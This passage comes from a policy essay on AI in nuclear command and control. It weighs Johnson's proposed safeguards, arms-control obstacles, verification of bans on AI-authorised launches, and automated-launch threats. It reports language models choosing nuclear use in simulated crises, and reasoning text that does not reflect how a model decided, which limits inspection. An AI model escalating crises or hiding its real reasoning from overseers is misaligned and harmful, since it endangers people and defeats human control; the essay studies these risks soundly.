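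Johnson warns that technical controls "might not necessarily reduce the risk of escalation", because political and strategic considerations will be central to any decision to escalate. The flash war supports his caution. Chinese leaders feared that an American strike was about to disarm them, and leaders in that position would be tempted to override a pause. A circuit breaker would work best earlier in the crisis, before either side believed it could lose its forces by waiting.

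The 2025 policy note also says that several people should have to confirm any high-stakes military action. A group of Nobel laureates made a narrower appeal for a "two-person rule" on the use of nuclear force, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. Such a rule would constrain leaders who can now order a nuclear strike alone. In the United States only the president can order one, and Singer notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can.

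Johnson's evidence on social loafing suggests that if several people read the same assessment from the same program, each may assume that another has checked it, so their agreement would mean little. The extra confirmation would be more valuable if it came from someone who used different sources. Before the Chinese strike, that person might have learned that the extra American radio traffic could have come from the bomber flight.

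### Testing, training and review

Johnson wants developers to test military AI in realistic simulations, under extreme conditions and against people trying to fool it, so that states don't deploy half-tested software like that in the flash war. He also wants developers to keep monitoring the AI afterwards, because new data and surroundings can make it behave unexpectedly.

Such testing would probably catch many ordinary faults, but there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers to provide realistic data. Klare and Liang describe how simulated data could mislead. A warning system trained on thousands of imaginary surprise attacks might learn to react to signs that mean nothing in practice, and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. The United States also could not test its software against China's secret systems, so each program in the flash war might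 have passed all of its own country's tests and still reacted badly to the other.

Johnson also wants military personnel to learn the limits of the systems they use. In a footnote to his 2020 article, he reports that people explicitly warned about automation bias and trained to resist it made fewer errors of certain kinds. But the flash war depends on the decisions of political leaders, who may not have had this training. Training would help most if it included them and the advisers who brief them.

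AI could assist with that training. Johnson suggests using machine learning alongside traditional tabletop wargames to find situations in which nuclear risks might arise. A computer can run far more variations of a crisis than a room of officers, but it may also give them a distorted picture of how people behave. Singer cites a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Officers who practised against these models might come to expect escalation from real opponents, so they would need to check the results against games played by people.

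In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls for a broader check, with regular, independent reviews of nuclear and related systems to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible. She argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave as their designers intended or that human judgement remains central. They would also have to examine uses of AI outside the launch process, such as intelligence analysis and targeting.

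Such a review would complement Johnson's list, because a government can't simplify or separate its systems until it knows where they use AI. Reviewers might also have asked why a logistics program was giving advice on a confrontation with China. But they could only recommend changes, and the leaders in Johnson's story were so rushed that they didn't finish their own tests.

### Changing the nuclear posture

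The posture changes in Johnson's 2020 footnote, especially no first use and storing warheads separately, might have done more to stop the flash war than any of his technical measures.

If the United States had adopted a no-first-use policy, its software's advice to answer a conventional attack with a nuclear strike would have contradicted that policy. An adviser could have rejected the advice without showing that the software had misread the situation. The policy would not have prevented the attack on Guam, but the war might have stayed conventional.

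A president could still break the promise, and many American allies rely on the threat of nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Physical measures would be harder to reverse quickly. If the warheads had been in storage, the United States could not have carried out the "immediate" strike that its software recommended. But a race to reassemble the weapons would also be dangerous.

Johnson notes that China already had a no-first-use policy in 2020 and kept its warheads separate from their delivery systems. He also cites Chinese military publications suggesting that the country might move towards launching on warning, or firing before an enemy's missiles arrive. That would give Chinese leaders less time to question their software. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation and declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is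 to deter nuclear attack.

### What governments have promised

The United States made its first official commitment on AI and nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised that people would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk that Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later that year. McGuire recalls that when he first suggested such a promise in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea strange and asked why anyone would let AI make the decision.

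On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi, who served in the administration that negotiated these words, describes them as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. He does not call them an agreement, but he still counts them as a success. Scharre and Depp call China's public commitment a valuable first step.

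The 2024 statement covers only the decision, which people made in the flash war. The American promise of 2022 also covers the actions that inform the decision, so it might require someone to examine an AI warning before the president acts on it. But an officer who merely read the warning aloud might also count as a human in the loop. Neither text specifies how carefully the person must check the warning, or with what information.

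The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025. Its non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. It also warned that AI could distort decisions and shorten the time for making them, which is similar to Johnson's concerns.

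The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France thus voted against a text that took note of their own pledges of human control and asked them to explain publicly how they would apply it.

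## Could such measures be agreed and verified?

Johnson doubts that great powers will sign a formal agreement on military AI or that anyone could verify one. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, he gives several reasons: AI has many civilian uses and no settled definition, states hide their capabilities, technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, nuclear doctrines differ, and an agreement between two powers would no longer be enough.

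Past arms control offers a way to judge these obstacles. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre examine attempts to restrict weapons from the crossbow to the nuclear missile. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and can carry it out. States want limits on weapons that seem horrible or destabilising and offer little military advantage, which is why most have given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. A limit is easier to carry out if the rule is clear, armed forces are unlikely to break it by accident, rivals can check compliance, and few countries have to agree. Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI is unworkable but that limits on particular uses might succeed.

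### Johnson's obstacles

Johnson argues that arms control depends on telling one kind of weapon from another, which is hard with a technology as varied as AI. The term "AI" is also ambiguous. In 2021 Johnson wrote that AI was not yet part of any state's nuclear targeting, command or launch systems. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues wrote in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) that the United States and other countries had used various AI techniques in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) since the Cold War. Both statements could be true if they use "AI" in different senses, and a government could exploit the same ambiguity in a treaty.

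However, a treaty might not need to define AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all military AI to banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century. States never tried to do that, but they did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. Nuclear powers could likewise promise never to launch a nuclear weapon without a person's order, whatever software they use.

Even that rule would leave hard cases, such as the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe in *Delegating Destruction*. Once activated, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker. A person still made the final decision, but the system determined which person had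 the authority to make it.

Secrecy, Johnson's second obstacle, need not rule out every agreement. He notes that Cold War deterrence worked largely because each side knew the other could destroy it. Governments therefore have reason to show that they can retaliate while hiding how. Missile treaties allowed for this, since inspectors could count missiles without learning much about how to stop them. Inspectors who read command software could learn a great deal, so secrecy is a much greater obstacle to such inspections than to public declarations.

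History partly supports Johnson's fear that treaties will be obsolete before they take effect. Before the First World War, states banned only projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically legal. The ban on blinding lasers has done better because it covers any laser weapon designed to blind people, whatever its power. A rule about who may order a nuclear launch would also stay relevant for longer, because better software would not change what it forbids. Technical standards for warning systems would probably need frequent revision.

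Lamberth and Scharre add that it may be easier to ban weapons on which armed forces do not yet rely. In his 2021 article on inadvertent escalation, Johnson similarly saw a "narrow window" in which nuclear powers could agree on norms and write them into international law. That view is hard to reconcile with his complaint a year earlier that treaties take too long. The window has probably narrowed since 2021, given that the head of US Strategic Command now calls AI integral to the command's mission.

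Johnson suggested in his 2021 article that "asymmetric" arms control, in which the two sides accept different limits, could address differences in doctrine. For example, the United States might restrict its submarine-hunting drones while China promised not to adopt launch on warning. Each government would have to decide what the other's concession was worth, and Johnson noted in 2020 that such bargains have few precedents.

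The number of countries involved is less of an obstacle to agreement on nuclear launches than on drones. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, while many more can build armed drones. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from the Center for a New American Security, points out that agreements on weapons few states possess need few participants. But even nine may be too many to bring into an agreement. Johnson's 2021 list of nuclear powers that might agree on new norms leaves out North Korea, which he had earlier named among the states most likely to automate their retaliation.

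### Do rivals need good intentions?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, Johnson says that confidence-building needs benign intentions on all sides, yet he ends by urging great powers to coordinate their confidence-building measures. Taken literally, the condition would weaken his advice.

The history of aerial bombing, like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, suggests that the condition is too strong. Hitler's intentions were not benign, but according to Lamberth and Scharre, he at first refrained from ordering attacks on British cities because he feared that Britain would retaliate in kind. They also cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which the political scientist James Morrow found that reciprocity was the key to whether states obeyed the laws of war.

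Johnson's remark is therefore better read as a limit on his advice. Confidence-building will not stop a government that wants a war, but it can help rivals that both want to avoid one. Even then, an accident can undo the confidence they have built. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Autonomous weapons could make such accidents more common.

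Reciprocity also requires each side to see what the other is doing. The bombing of London was obvious, but American officials could not tell whether a computer in a Russian or Chinese command bunker had gained authority to launch missiles.

### Reliable software and kept promises

Johnson's 2020 article conflates two kinds of verification: software assurance, which tests or proves that a program behaves as its designers intended, and treaty verification, which checks that another state keeps an agreement.

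Johnson called it an "unanswered question" whether anyone could formally verify military AI. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. For a warning system, engineers would have to define in advance what counts as an attack, including in situations nobody has seen. If the system kept learning afterwards, the proof might no longer apply. Johnson concluded that safe military AI would probably need a new kind of algorithm.

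Making AI systems reliable and keeping launch decisions with people are separate problems. A perfectly reliable machine that launched missiles by itself would pass every test but break Johnson's proposed ban. A country that left every launch decision to people would comply with the ban, but it would still be dangerous if those people relied on warnings from faulty software.

Johnson's technical claims describe the AI of 2020. Models have since become far more capable but remain hard to inspect. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an inspector something to read. But that text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so it cannot prove that the model is safe.

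Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, does not yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. These problems are worst for large models. Engineers know much better how to test short programs that never learn, so a government that wanted its launch system to be easy to check could use one. But a rival would still have to confirm that this was the program in use.

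### What an inspector would have to see

If nuclear powers agreed to forbid AI from authorising launches and allowed foreign inspectors to check, the inspectors would first need a complete map of the routes by which an order could reach a weapon, including backup links to submarines and mobile launchers. The map would have to be complete because a machine could send its order through a single undeclared route.

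On each route, the inspectors would have to find the step at which a person acts and confirm that no software could supply the necessary codes or bypass that step. They would also have to check that the program they had examined was the one running on the equipment. As Lamberth and Scharre point out, a state could update its software after the inspectors left, which is much quicker than building another missile.

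Finally, the inspectors would need to know what orders the people operating the system had. An officer might have instructions to approve whatever the computer recommended. The system would then have a human in the loop, but the inspectors could not tell from its code that the human had no real choice.

A nuclear power is unlikely to show a rival all of this, because the map of launch routes would also be a list of targets for a first strike. Missiles have been easier to inspect than software. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but software gives off no comparable physical signal.

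Lamberth and Scharre consider four ways to check compliance with limits on military AI. Most of them would suit Johnson's proposed measures on conventional weapons better than his proposed launch ban.

| Method | Where it might work | Problem for a launch ban |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the software | Less secret military systems | Inspection exposes weaknesses, and the owner can change the software later |
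| Limit visible features, such as size or payload | A ban on all small armed drones | Launch software has no visible features |
| Regulate visible behaviour | Rules for uncrewed ships near other vessels | Rivals might see a violation only after a launch |
| Control chips and computing power | Training of the largest AI models | A launch program might need little computing power |

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that devices attached to military systems could alert inspectors to any software change. But a routine update just before a conflict could then look like a violation and worsen the crisis. Another option is to build the permitted functions into hardware that is hard to alter. Inspectors might, for instance, visit a sample of missile silos and check that nobody could launch the missiles without turning keys by hand. That would rule out a fully automatic launch from those silos, but it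 would not show whether a person or a machine had sent the order to the crew.

Johnson's 2021 article proposes that AI could help verify treaties. Image-recognition software could examine satellite pictures of missile factories and test ranges, and other programs could look for unusual patterns in large datasets. States might then need fewer inspectors inside sensitive facilities. This could strengthen limits on missiles or large drones, but satellite pictures cannot show how authority is divided between an officer and a computer.

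### Promises that nobody can check

Johnson thinks his proposed bans on AI-authorised launches and on malicious software in NC3 are worth exploring even as promises that can't be verified. He cites two agreements from 2015 as possible models.

In the first, a United Nations panel of government experts from countries including the United States, Russia and China endorsed voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. Five months later, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors eventually charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021, so they survived as a diplomatic standard, but they had not prevented a serious attack, apparently by a state that had helped to write them.

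The second is the US–China accord on commercial cyber theft, after which Chinese espionage fell. But the security company FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. Washington had also threatened sanctions shortly before the two leaders met. By late 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The accord may have reduced theft for a few years, but the effect of the promise is hard to separate from that of the pressure behind it.

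Both precedents give more support to Johnson's proposed ban on malicious software in NC3 than to the launch ban, because they concern acts that victims can discover. A power company notices an outage, and a business may find an intruder in its network. A state might likewise find malicious software in its NC3, although such software could stay hidden for years. A violation of the launch ban would happen entirely inside the violator's own command system.

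A ban on automated launch may still be worth having even if it can't be verified. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on its success. The United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War without a formal agreement. A country that suspected a rival of cheating would also have less reason to copy it than in a contest over missile numbers, since automating its own launches would not protect it from the rival's automated system.

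A promise to keep a human in the loop would at least have to be clear. The Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions and no means of holding each other accountable.

### Smaller steps

Wehsener and colleagues examined less demanding measures in a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the study, which included roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise with senior American officials and AI researchers. The team found "considerable obstacles" to a full arms control regime for AI and nuclear weapons, partly because governments do not yet know how much military benefit they would give up.

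The study sorts confidence-building measures into four groups: limits on particular uses of AI, shared standards for safety and responsible use, better communication in crises, and education and exchange of knowledge. It ranks versions of each by the effort and international cooperation they require. The easiest option for communicating about an incident involving an AI weapon is a WhatsApp message from an American ambassador to a foreign counterpart, and the most demanding is a hotline that the US president could use to speak to the Russian and Chinese leaders together.

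These ratings help governments decide where to start, but they do not measure how likely states are to agree to a step or how much it would reduce the risk of war. The study lists no Chinese or Russian officials among its participants, so it gives little evidence of what Beijing or Moscow would accept.

One of its findings could help with the safety standards Johnson proposed in 2025. Technical experts thought governments could be open about how they test AI without revealing sensitive methods. A state might publish the tests its warning software must pass while keeping the software secret. Rivals would learn something about how it checks its software, but would have to take its word for the results.

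Players in the tabletop exercise also trusted human advisers more than AI decision-support systems, which is at odds with Johnson's concern about automation bias. The researchers suggest this distrust may fade as people become familiar with the technology. If so, leaders might accept limits on AI advice more readily before they come to depend on it.

According to CNAS, sceptics of AI arms control argue that a general-purpose technology from the civilian world will be exceptionally hard to control. This is a strong objection to restricting who can have AI, especially now that private companies lead its development. It is a weaker objection to restricting AI in nuclear command, because governments still own the weapons and decide how to launch them. Fujimoto and Benz favour arms control for military AI, but they concede that it may be too early and see confidence-building as useful in the meantime.

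### A reason to refuse

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that some governments might have a reason to automate nuclear launches. Threats to attack another nuclear power often lack credibility because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. If a leader handed the decision to a computer, an enemy could no longer count on that leader to back down. Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that an aggressor could use a similar system to protect a conquest.

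They tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, that come to its aid. The researchers varied whether Russia would carry out the threat through an automated system. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), describes a sample of 800 UK citizens surveyed in September 2023. About 400 read each version of the threat.

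In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. They are more cautious in their research paper, where they call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent", though all three experiments gave at least some support to the theory. The respondents were reacting to an imaginary war, and few if any of them would make the decision in a real one. A real aggressor would have to convince its enemies that the machine existed and was switched on, which Johnson doubts a state could do before a crisis.

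Even a small or uncertain advantage could make agreement harder, because the governments most tempted by automated threats would be the least willing to give them up. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. They consider automation extremely dangerous and do not recommend it, but they want states to prepare in case an adversary tries it.

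This kind of violation would at least be hard to hide, since a machine meant to frighten an enemy works only if the enemy knows about it. NATO would learn of the Russian system when Russia made the threat. Inspections would matter more for a system that a government kept secret, perhaps to ensure retaliation if its leaders died. A government could also claim to have a machine it had never built, and without inspections its enemies would struggle to disprove the claim.
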